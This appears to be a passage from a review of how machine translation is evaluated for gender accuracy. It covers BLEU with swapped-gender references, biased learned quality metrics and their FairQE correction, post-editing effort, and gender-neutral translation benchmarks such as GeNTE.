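The fast German system got fewer than half as many female mechanics and plumbers right as the ordinary one. Accuracy fell by 16.8 points for the women but only 3.9 for men in the same jobs, so the system hadn't just become worse at translating words like "mechanic". It may have lost some of the feminine forms, which are probably rarer in the training data, or become worse at using the gender cue. The published tables give only the share of correct translations, so they don't show how often a masculine form, rather than some other word, replaced a lost feminine one.

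Most researchers would notice a loss of two BLEU points, although Renduchintala and colleagues describe the losses as small. The individual speed-ups show more clearly that BLEU can barely change when gender accuracy falls. Average attention lowered BLEU by only 0.1 points in German and 0.3 in Spanish, but accuracy for women in "male" jobs fell by about eight points in both languages. Greedy search lowered BLEU by 0.5 points in both languages and changed that accuracy by less than two points. An engineer choosing between the two by BLEU would pick average attention, even though it reduced gender accuracy far more.

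In German, average attention even raised accuracy on stereotypical sentences, from 67.7% to 68.5%. The two-number model predicts this pattern if the cue weakens and the prior stays the same. Perhaps the decoder can no longer give extra weight to a feminine word it has just produced, such as *Schwester* ("sister"), when it generates the word for "mechanic".

Across all 56 versions, BLEU and accuracy on stereotypical sentences fell by similar percentages, while accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences fell much faster. The researchers conclude that BLEU on an ordinary test set reflects only the stereotypical cases. That goes a little too far, because a percentage drop in BLEU isn't comparable to a percentage drop in accuracy. The test also has some flaws. For example, its Spanish dictionary, as printed, swaps the masculine and feminine forms of the plural "mechanics". But such errors affect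 slow and fast systems alike.

### A second reference with the gender swapped

BLEU can measure gender accuracy if researchers add a second reference with the wrong gender. Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Gender in Danger?* with MuST-SHE, a test set of about 1,070 segments from TED talks for each language pair. Every segment contains at least one gender-neutral English word that needs a masculine or feminine translation. For "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", said by a woman, the correct Italian reference is *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai*. The wrong reference is identical except that it has *nato e cresciuto*. The researchers score the same output against both references and subtract one score from the other.

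The sentence about the accounting clerk shows why this works. The correct reference has *mi amiga* and the swapped one has *mi amigo*.

| Output | BLEU, correct reference | BLEU, swapped reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mi amiga* | 100 | 76 | +24 |
| *mi amigo* | 76 | 100 | −24 |
| *mi perro* ("my dog") | 76 | 76 | 0 |

Ordinary BLEU gives the dog and the male friend the same score, but the difference between the scores against the two references separates them. It doesn't separate the dog from *mi compañera*, another feminine term for a friend or companion, which also gets a difference of zero because it matches neither reference.

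Bentivogli and colleagues used the method on speech translation systems. A cascade system transcribes the speech and then translates the text, which loses the sound of the speaker's voice. A direct system translates from the audio. The researchers also tested a cascade with a label for the speaker's gender. In the French results below, the last two columns show how many of the reference's gendered words each system produced in the right and in the wrong gender.

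| System | BLEU, correct | BLEU, swapped | Difference | Right gender (%) | Wrong gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 27.9 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 46.0 | 19.0 |
| Cascade | 32.2 | 30.1 | 2.1 | 49.6 | 20.5 |
| Cascade with label | 32.2 | 28.6 | 3.6 | 57.2 | 11.3 |

Ordinary BLEU stayed at 32.2 with the label, although the system got many more genders right. The test has about 2,000 gendered words among 30,000, so the label added about 150 words with the right gender and removed about 185 with the wrong one. By the estimate from the first section, this should widen the difference between the two BLEU scores by roughly 1.4 points, and it widened by 1.5. Ordinary BLEU should also have risen by about 0.7 points, so the labelled system probably lost about as many matches elsewhere as it gained from gender.

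Bentivogli and colleagues also warn that a higher BLEU score alone doesn't prove better control of gender, and cite Vanmassenhove and colleagues' study of speaker labels as an example. Bentivogli and colleagues' own labelled system showed a larger difference, which supports the earlier study's claim that labels help, but this is visible in BLEU only with the swapped reference. A swapped reference could also have shown how much of the earlier study's French gain came from gender.

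Even the difference between the scores is a coarse measure. The direct and cascade systems tie on it in both French and Italian, but counting the gendered words puts the cascade slightly ahead in French and the direct system ahead in Italian. Word counts are also imperfect, because about a third of the gendered words match neither reference. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* therefore reports the share of gendered words that the system produced in either gender and measures accuracy only on those. By this measure, the French cascade got about 71% right without the label and 83% with it.

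Nearly all of this gain came from sentences in which people talked about themselves. When the speaker was a woman, the share of words with the right gender rose from 20.4% to 53.7% in these sentences. When the gender cue was in the sentence, as in "she'd get together with two of her dearest friends", the share of feminine words with the right gender fell slightly, from 56.3% to 54.2%. The speaker's gender is irrelevant in such sentences, and in about half of them it differs from the gender of the person mentioned. The larger BLEU difference therefore doesn't mean that the labelled system became better at following cues in the sentence.

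### What happens to the rest of the sentence

*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) applied similar ideas to Wikipedia sentences and eight target languages. In one part of the test, each sentence has two versions, such as "Many of her short stories" and "Many of his short stories", and each version has its own reference translation. In the other part, the gender cue is in one of the two preceding sentences.

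Their accuracy measure looks for words that occur only in the reference with the wrong gender. If the correct reference has *el bibliotecario* and the wrong one *la bibliotecaria*, an output with *bibliotecaria* is an error. In symbols, where each *W* is a set of words, a translation is wrong if

$$(W_{\text{swapped}}\setminus W_{\text{correct}})\cap W_{\text{output}}\neq\varnothing$$

MT-GenEval counts a pair of sentences as correct only if both translations are right. Its measure agrees reasonably well with professional translators, with F-scores from 0.80 to 0.89, but this agreement was checked only on the part of the test set that includes preceding sentences. The measure is also more lenient than WinoMT's, which counts a word of undetectable gender as an error. MT-GenEval accepts any output that avoids the listed wrong words, so an empty translation would score 100%.

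The part with preceding sentences is evenly balanced between women and men, so a system that translates one sentence at a time should score about 50%. Human judges put three commercial systems close to that, between 50.5% and 61.3% depending on the language. But a German system that Currey and colleagues trained without context scored 66.7% on the automatic measure. They suggest it picked up hints from other words in the sentence. The measure's leniency could also have raised the score, if it missed wrong-gender synonyms. Training with context raised the German score to 73.6%.

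On the paired sentences, BLEU was 9.6 points higher for the masculine versions than for the feminine ones on average for the three commercial systems, and up to 15.3 points higher in Russian. Arabic was the exception, with a gap of at most 0.4. BLEU is so sensitive to gender here because every sentence contains gendered words, while a news text contains few.

Wrong genders may not account for the whole BLEU gap. In a pilot check, a German speaker read the sentences with the largest gaps in each direction and found that the rest of the sentence often differed in quality too. One system that the researchers had trained themselves translated "I wanted my father back" as *weil ich meinen Vater wollte* ("because I wanted my father"), which is close. With "mother", it wrote *weil ich meine Mutter pflegte* ("because I took care of my mother"). Every gender in that sentence is correct, so WinoMT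 and the accuracy measure wouldn't detect what looks like a stereotype about daughters or mothers, but comparing BLEU scores can reveal it. This evidence comes only from one reader and the most extreme sentences in one language, and the BLEU gap doesn't separate wrong genders from other mistakes.

### Learned metrics and the masculine form

Many researchers now prefer learned metrics such as COMET. Some of these, including the version of COMET that Tran and colleagues used to test gender labels in prompts, perform quality estimation, which means scoring a translation against the source sentence instead of a reference translation. Learned metrics don't count matching words, so they could in principle detect that a wrong gender changes the meaning.

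Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested eleven ways of estimating translation quality. Seven are specialised networks from the CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX families, and four are general language models prompted for a score from 0 to 100. The researchers used human translations that differ only in gender, taken from MT-GenEval and other test sets.

When the English gave no cue, the masculine and feminine versions should have received the same score, but most metrics scored the masculine higher in most languages. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) later measured this gap for several metrics in *FairQE*. CometKiwi 22 scored the feminine versions 0.6 to 2.2% lower, depending on the language, and the larger CometKiwi 23 XL scored them 9.7% lower in French.

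A preference of a few per cent can matter because developers often use these metrics to filter training data, discarding sentence pairs that score below a cut-off. On Italian sentences without a cue, a typical threshold of 0.8 on CometKiwi 23 XXL would keep 75% of the masculine translations but only 63% of the equally good feminine ones. The remaining training data would then contain fewer feminine forms. Zaranis and colleagues did not train a system on such data, so the effect on its translations is unknown.

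When the English did give a cue, the researchers counted an error each time a metric failed to score the translation with the right gender higher. The table shows error rates for some of the metrics, as percentages averaged over eight languages.

| Metric | Cue in the same sentence | Cue in an earlier sentence, men | Cue in an earlier sentence, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11 | 32 | 25 |
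| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| xCOMET XXL | 8 | 7 | 32 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 24 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31 | 38 | 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 79 | 96 |

The better specialised metrics are fairly reliable when the sentence contains "she" or "he", but much less reliable when they have to use an earlier sentence. They weren't trained to use earlier sentences. The researchers simply placed the earlier English sentence in front of both the source and the translation.

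Many of the language models' errors are ties. When the gender cue was in an earlier sentence, Mistral 7B gave the masculine and feminine translations the same score 85% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 38% of the time. These models mostly give round scores such as 85, 90 and 95, which are too coarse to reflect a difference of one or two words. Mistral 7B therefore looks almost unbiased on sentences without a cue, for the same reason that a system with a ΔS of zero can look unbiased on WinoMT, but it would be a poor choice for testing a debiasing method.

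When the earlier sentence was translated as well, CometKiwi 22's error rate fell from 32% to 10% for men but rose from 25% to 28% for women. Zaranis and colleagues report 6.68 times as many errors for women as for men, but that figure is an average of eight ratios, some of them above 9. The average error rates differ by a factor of only 2.8. The translation system could also have used masculine forms for the woman in the earlier sentence, in which case there would be some reason for the metric to score a masculine form higher. The trend was similar with a second translation system, but that system could have made the same mistakes.

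A biased metric can also affect translations directly if a system produces several candidates and uses the metric to pick the best. The researchers had TowerInstruct write 50 candidates for each sentence without a gender cue. In its ordinary output, masculine matches with the references exceeded feminine ones by 45.7 points. Selecting candidates with CometKiwi 22 raised this gap to 46.8, while CometKiwi 23 XXL lowered it to 43.5. The rise of about one point is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that CometKiwi 22 amplifies the bias, and most of the imbalance was already in the ordinary output.

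### Correcting the score

Jang and colleagues also propose a correction, FairQE. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, looks for words that bear on a person's gender and rewrites the translation with other genders. An ordinary metric then scores all the versions, and the language model gives the original translation a score of its own. The final score is

$$q=w\,q_{\text{LLM}}+(1-w)\,q_{\text{metric}},\qquad w=\frac{B}{1+B}$$

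where *B* measures the metric's bias on this sentence. If the English has no cue, *B* is five times the gap between the metric's highest and lowest scores for the different versions. If there is a cue, *B* is five times the amount by which the metric prefers a version with the wrong gender. A metric that shows no bias keeps full control of the score.

For example, suppose the metric gives the masculine version 0.86 and the feminine version 0.82, and the language model gives both 0.90. The metric's gap is 0.04, so *B* is 0.2 and *w* is one sixth. The final scores are 0.867 and 0.833, so the gap shrinks by only a sixth. The reported improvement is larger. Averaged over six languages, CometKiwi 22 scored feminine versions 1.5% below masculine ones before the correction and 0.6% below afterwards. The language model's own scores were no fairer than the metric's on average, so the gain probably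 comes from a minority of sentences where the metric's gap was large and the language model's wasn't.

For sentences with a gender cue, the correction raised CometKiwi 22's accuracy from 55.3% to 74.0% in Hindi. In German, accuracy was already 99.2% and rose to 99.7%. One version of MetricX improved from 34.1% to 56.0% in Arabic, but that is still hardly better than guessing.

Jang and colleagues also report that FairQE agrees better than CometKiwi 22 with experts' ratings of English–German translations in general. On a combined measure of agreement, FairQE scored 0.812, CometKiwi 22 scored 0.743 and BLEU scored 0.742. So the correction did no general harm, but the gain may have little to do with gender. The same language model scored 0.830 when it only listed translation errors, so adding its output would probably have helped anyway.

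### Editing the same translation twice

None of these scores shows how much work a wrong gender causes. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this by having 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. The participants were told to make the person in each sentence either feminine or masculine. In most of the experiment, two different people edited the same output, one for each gender, so differences in text difficulty cannot explain the results.

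Each row of the table covers 250 sentences per gender. Times are in hours and minutes, and edits are per 100 words.

| Text and editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits, feminine | Edits, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, with a gender cue | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, speakers about themselves | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Italian, no cue | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
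| Spanish, no cue | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| German, no cue | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian, no cue, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 |

On average, feminine versions took about twice as long as masculine ones and needed about three times as many edits. (The paper's summary gives the figure as four times, but its average edits are 12.74 and 3.98.) The effect of gender is clearest in the students' results, because they changed little besides the gendered words.

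The rows without a cue show how much extra editing a masculine default causes. If the system writes *professore* for "professor", a woman has to change the word and a man doesn't, although neither the masculine nor the feminine form mistranslates the English. The first row is the relevant one for the use of gender cues, because the English there said "she" or "he". The feminine versions still took 36% longer to edit. Wrong genders probably caused much of this difference, but not necessarily all of it, since the feminine and masculine source sentences had separate translations that could differ in other ways too.

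Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the cost of the professionals' Italian texts. Under a common scheme, a translator earns 3.15 cents per word for texts that need fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 3.6 cents for those that need 10 to 20. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits and the masculine ones 4.6, so the same 5,629 words would cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine. This 14% difference depends heavily on the 10-edit threshold, because with one edit fewer per 100 words, the feminine versions would have cost the same as the masculine ones. Under the other common scheme, a flat rate per word, the customer pays the same for both and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

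Finally, they checked whether automatic scores predicted the difference in effort. For each sentence, they took the difference between BLEU against the feminine reference and BLEU against the masculine one. Its correlation with the difference in effort was −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time. A negative sign is expected, because higher BLEU should mean less work, but −0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation between sentences. COMET was an even worse predictor. The two measures of effort correlated with each other at 0.54.

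This is a harsh test of BLEU, which works poorly on single sentences. One wrong gender in the accounting clerk sentence can lower the score by 24 points or 9, depending on its position, though an editor needs to change only one word in either case. Editors also differ in speed and in how much they change. These differences partly cancel out over hundreds of sentences, so BLEU differences might still rank several systems correctly by the extra work they cause for women. The study tested only Google Translate, so it can't show whether they do.

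## Translations that avoid gender altogether

When an English sentence doesn't reveal a person's gender, a translator can often find a wording that doesn't reveal it either. These translations don't require a gender-neutral model.

In a doctoral thesis on inclusive translation, Andrea Piergentili distinguishes conservative techniques, which use standard words, from innovative ones, which represent non-binary people explicitly. Most of the examples in the table come from two test sets, one in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) and the other in *Reasoning About Gender* (Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues, 2026).

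| Technique | Gendered wording | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Noun with one form | Italian *il maestro* (the teacher) | *l'insegnante* |
| Collective noun | Italian *i dottori* (the doctors) | *il personale medico* (the medical staff) |
| Rephrasing | Spanish *los pensionistas* (the pensioners) | *quienes reciben pensiones* (those who receive pensions) |
| Rephrasing | German *die Rentner* (the pensioners) | *die Menschen in Rente* (the people in retirement) |
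| Paired forms | Italian *il lavoratore* (the worker) | *il lavoratore o la lavoratrice* |
| New ending | Italian *il lavoratore* | *lə lavoratorə* |
| New ending | German *der Kandidat* (the candidate) | *der:die Kandidat:in* |

Paired forms are not strictly neutral, since they mention only men and women. Collective nouns work for groups but not for one person, such as a doctor. The options also depend on the language. German *die Teilnehmenden* ("the participants") is neutral because German plural articles are the same for all genders, but Italian *partecipanti* still takes the masculine article *i* or the feminine *le*.

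### How 21 systems responded to a missing gender cue

In *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025) tested 21 systems from a 2024 translation competition on translating English into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. They wrote pairs of short dialogues that differ only in whether the reader can tell a person's gender. For example, the stubborn person is a man in "'You're stubborn,' I said to him" but could be of any gender in "'I'm stubborn,' I said to him".

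The researchers looked only at how each system translated the adjective. Limiting the test to adjectives makes neutral wording fairly easy, because many adjectives have a synonym with the same form for both genders. For "fit", a Spanish translator can write *fuerte* or *en forma* instead of choosing between *musculoso* and *musculosa*.

A system can also write *fuerte* without noticing that the gender is unknown. Dawkins and colleagues therefore measured the change in neutral wording between the two versions:

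$$\Delta N = N_{\text{unknown}} - N_{\text{known}}$$

Each *N* is the share of adjectives that the system translated neutrally. When the gender was known, this share averaged 39% in Spanish and 19% in both Czech and Icelandic, mostly because the systems happened to choose adjectives whose form doesn't change with gender. When "I" or "you" left the gender open, the share changed by no more than 3 percentage points for any system in any language, and most systems wrote more masculine forms.

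"They" had more effect, in sentences such as "'I think I'm cautious,' they said to the pretty nurse". Five systems, each in one language, produced noticeably more gender-neutral adjectives with "they" than with "he" or "she".

| System | Language | Neutral after "he" or "she" (%) | Rise after "they" (points) | Main technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | Icelandic | 22 | 18.0 | Paired endings |
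| Aya23 | Icelandic | 30 | 7.8 | Neuter forms, other parts of speech |
| CUNI-GA | Czech | 20 | 8.1 | Adjectives with one form |
| Online-W | Czech | 19 | 7.3 | Adjectives with one form |
| Unbabel-Tower | Czech | 19 | 7.3 | Adjectives with one form |

Each of the four smaller rises is only about 13 or 14 of the 176 test sentences with "they". Claude's rise is clearer, but it came entirely from bracketed endings that give both a masculine and a feminine form. Its use of the other techniques fell by 3.5 points, so Claude responded to the unknown gender by giving both genders. No system responded to "they" in Spanish, although Spanish had the most neutral adjectives to begin with.

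In another experiment, Dawkins and colleagues added adverbs with a gender stereotype, such as "gently" or "brusquely", to a speaker's "I said". In Czech translations, Claude 3.5 made 64% of adjectives masculine when there was no adverb, 78% with a stereotypically masculine adverb and 48% with a stereotypically feminine one. The share of gender-neutral adjectives stayed at 16 to 17%. The systems seem to choose an adjective first and then its gender, so they rarely use a different adjective to avoid marking gender.

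### "They" and newer pronouns

In *What about "em"?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) studied how three commercial systems translated gendered and gender-neutral pronouns from English into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian, and from Danish into English. The neutral pronouns included "they" and neopronouns, which are newly coined pronouns such as "ey/em". Neutral pronouns often led to errors in grammar and meaning, and the translations often lost the neutrality, which could misgender the person described.

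Later work has mostly measured how systems handle "they" and new gender-neutral word endings. Manna and colleagues also used "they", but to measure masculine defaults. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) released Neo-GATE, a test set for translating English into Italian with new endings, and explored ways to prompt language models to use these endings.

In a 2026 study, Di Natale and colleagues took 272 Italian sentences based on legal and administrative texts and changed one word in each to a gender-fair form with a new ending. They then asked DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, to translate the sentences into non-binary German.

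| Form of the Italian word | V3, non-binary German (%) | R1, non-binary German (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Collective noun | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Asterisk, *lavorator\** | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| Schwa, *lavoratorə* | 43.3 | 83.3 |
| All 12 forms tested | 50.7 | 74.6 |

R1 handled new endings much better, but both models made mistakes with them. R1 wrote *Die Kandidat:in*, which combines an inclusive noun with a feminine article. It also turned *tutt\** ("everyone") into *All\**, although German puts the asterisk between the masculine and feminine parts of a word instead of replacing the ending. The Italian word for "professional", written with a schwa, became *Beruf* ("profession"), perhaps because the model splits the unfamiliar word into unhelpful pieces. These categories have only 20 to 30 sentences each, so small differences between them mean little.

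### Instructions to write neutrally

The 21-system test did not request gender-neutral translations. Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) tested how much requesting them helps in *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation*. They used English sentences with no gender cue and read 200 Italian translations from each system. Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt avoided gendered words in only about 3% of sentences, including partial successes. With three examples of neutral translation in the prompt, GPT-4 produced fully neutral translations 65 to 70% of the time and partly neutral ones another 15%.

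So GPT-4 could write neutrally but didn't do so by default. With the best prompts, the evaluators found over 60% of its neutral wording acceptable and 20 to 30% borderline. For example, *l'autorità giudiziaria* ("the judicial authority") worked well for "the judges", but *tre persone* ("three people") lost too much of the meaning of "three actors in this field".

Every sentence in this experiment needed a neutral translation, so a model that neutralised everything would have done perfectly.

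### Neutral wording in the wrong place

Neutral wording is sometimes a mistake. One English sentence from the European Parliament mentions a woman who "has a sister who is a Commissioner". A professional translator who had to make the Italian translation gender-neutral wrote that she "is closely related" to "a member of the Commission", which omits that the relative is her sister. Two other translators given the same task didn't produce a neutral version.

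The example comes from GeNTE, a test set described in *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023), by Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues. It has 750 English sentences that give no gender and 750 that do. A system that always writes neutrally gets the first half right and the second half wrong, and one that never does gets the reverse. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), an evaluation challenge that uses GeNTE, likewise says that a model shouldn't extend neutral wording to people whose gender is known or relevant. ΔN also detects this error, because a system that always writes neutrally scores zero.

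A sentence with a gendered pronoun does not always need a gendered translation. In "I would like to thank Commissioner Byrne for his cooperation", "his" refers to a particular man. In "It is up to an accused employer to prove his innocence", it refers to any employer, and GeNTE treats the sentence as needing a neutral translation.

Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues extended GeNTE to Spanish, German and Greek and tested five language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to label the English sentence as "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly. The labels were usually right, and the models consistently used the correct gender when the English gave one. But after labelling a sentence "neutral", many models still wrote a gendered translation more than half of the time.

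The labels may also overstate how well the models interpret the sentences. When the researchers estimated which parts of the prompt influenced the largest Qwen model, they found that sentences without a gender cue had little influence on their own labels. They suggest that the model looks for words like "she" and treats the sentence as neutral when it finds none. This shortcut would fail on the example of the accused employer.

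GeNTE also leaves out the harder case of a sentence that needs a gendered translation for one person and a neutral one for another. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", the developer should be feminine and the designer neutral. GeNTE's creators edited its sentences so that everyone in them needs the same treatment, so a system could do well on it without being able to treat two people in one sentence differently.

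### Why BLEU penalises neutral wording

BLEU counts matching runs of words, so it penalises a neutral translation whenever the reference is masculine. One example, shortened from a sentence in the multilingual test set, is "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". The masculine reference is "I pensionati sono favorevoli a un rafforzamento del diritto penale." The neutral reference, also by a professional translator, begins "Chi percepisce una pensione è favorevole" ("Whoever receives a pension is in favour") and ends the same way.

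| Output begins | BLEU, masculine reference | BLEU, neutral reference |
|---|---|---|
| *I pensionati sono favorevoli* (masculine) | 100 | 48 |
| *Le pensionate sono favorevoli* (feminine) | 79 | 48 |
| *Le persone in pensione sono favorevoli* (neutral) | 65 | 49 |

The correct neutral translation gets a lower BLEU score against the masculine reference than the feminine translation does, even though the feminine one wrongly implies that all the pensioners are women. The neutral translation replaces two words with four, so more of its word sequences fail to match the reference.

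A neutral reference hardly helps here. The neutral output scores only one point higher against it than the gendered outputs do, because the neutral output and the reference use different words. The neutral output also scores higher against the masculine reference (65) than against the neutral one (49), so comparing the two scores would wrongly classify it as gendered. This problem is common because neutral wordings vary so much. When three translators independently neutralised the same GeNTE sentences, all three chose the same wording only about 14% of the time.

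*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* tested this comparison on translations by Amazon and DeepL. The systems had produced only one neutral translation for 100 sentences, so the researchers inserted neutral wording by hand. BLEU correctly identified 92 to 93% of the gendered translations but only 52 to 53% of the neutral ones, hardly better than guessing. On average, COMET scored the neutral translations slightly higher against the gendered references than against the neutral ones. COMET measures similarity of meaning, and the gendered and neutral versions mean nearly the same thing.

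The researchers instead trained a classifier to label Italian sentences as gendered or neutral without a reference translation. It labelled 87 to 91% of each kind correctly. It labelled far more of Amazon's and DeepL's unedited translations neutral than human readers did, but it ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

More recent studies use language models as judges. In the multilingual study, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human annotators on 92% of 1,000 translations. Di Natale and colleagues found 88% agreement for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 on 544 German translations, but the models missed more than a quarter of the translations that used only one gender. Most of these disagreements involved compounds such as *Bürgerservice* ("citizen service"), which the human annotator counted as masculine because it contains *Bürger*. Some German speakers would not count such compounds as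 masculine, so not all of these disagreements are clear model errors.

### Arguments for and against neutral wording

One argument for neutral wording is that readers don't understand masculine forms as neutral. Di Natale and colleagues cite experiments in which masculine nouns made people think mainly of men. Neutral wording also avoids calling a non-binary person a man or a woman when the English text doesn't specify their gender.

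Neutral wording can be clumsy, as its opponents say. GeNTE's neutral references for sentences without a gender cue are on average 9% longer than the gendered ones. GPT-4 translated "journalists and human rights activists" with two phrases beginning *persone* ("people"), which two evaluators found awkward. A third found the translation unacceptable, partly because people who work in journalism are not necessarily journalists. But neutral wording can also be easy to read. Di Natale and colleagues mention a 2014 study of German legal language in which readers found role nouns without gender marking easier to understand than generic masculine ones.

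Many readers seem willing to accept gender-neutral translations. In a survey of 98 people for *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?*, participants preferred the neutral Italian translation in 42.5% of responses, had no preference in 36.5% and preferred the gendered one in 21%. They penalised neutral translations that changed the meaning or tone, and favoured neutral language mostly in formal situations. The researchers suspect that some participants supported inclusive language on principle, so the general public may be less enthusiastic.

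Gendered wording is also the convention. About 97% of the European Parliament sentences collected for GeNTE had gendered Italian translations. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2026) reports a similar pattern in French text written by language models, though it studied answers to general prompts, not translations. About 28% of the answers showed a bias towards masculine generics, meaning masculine words used for mixed groups or people of unknown gender. The figure rose to about 79% when the prompt contained such words.

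People also disagree about whether a translation should make gender visible. Paired forms make women visible, and new endings can do the same for non-binary people, but a neutral phrase like *il personale medico* shows nobody's gender. Whether this is a drawback depends on the purpose of the text.

A system that writes neutrally only when necessary keeps the information in the source, but any awkward wording mainly affects people whose gender isn't stated. Dawkins and colleagues warn that this could give non-binary people worse translations than men and women. Neutral wording for everyone would remove that difference, but it would also lose information, for example by translating the Commissioner's "sister" as a "close relative".
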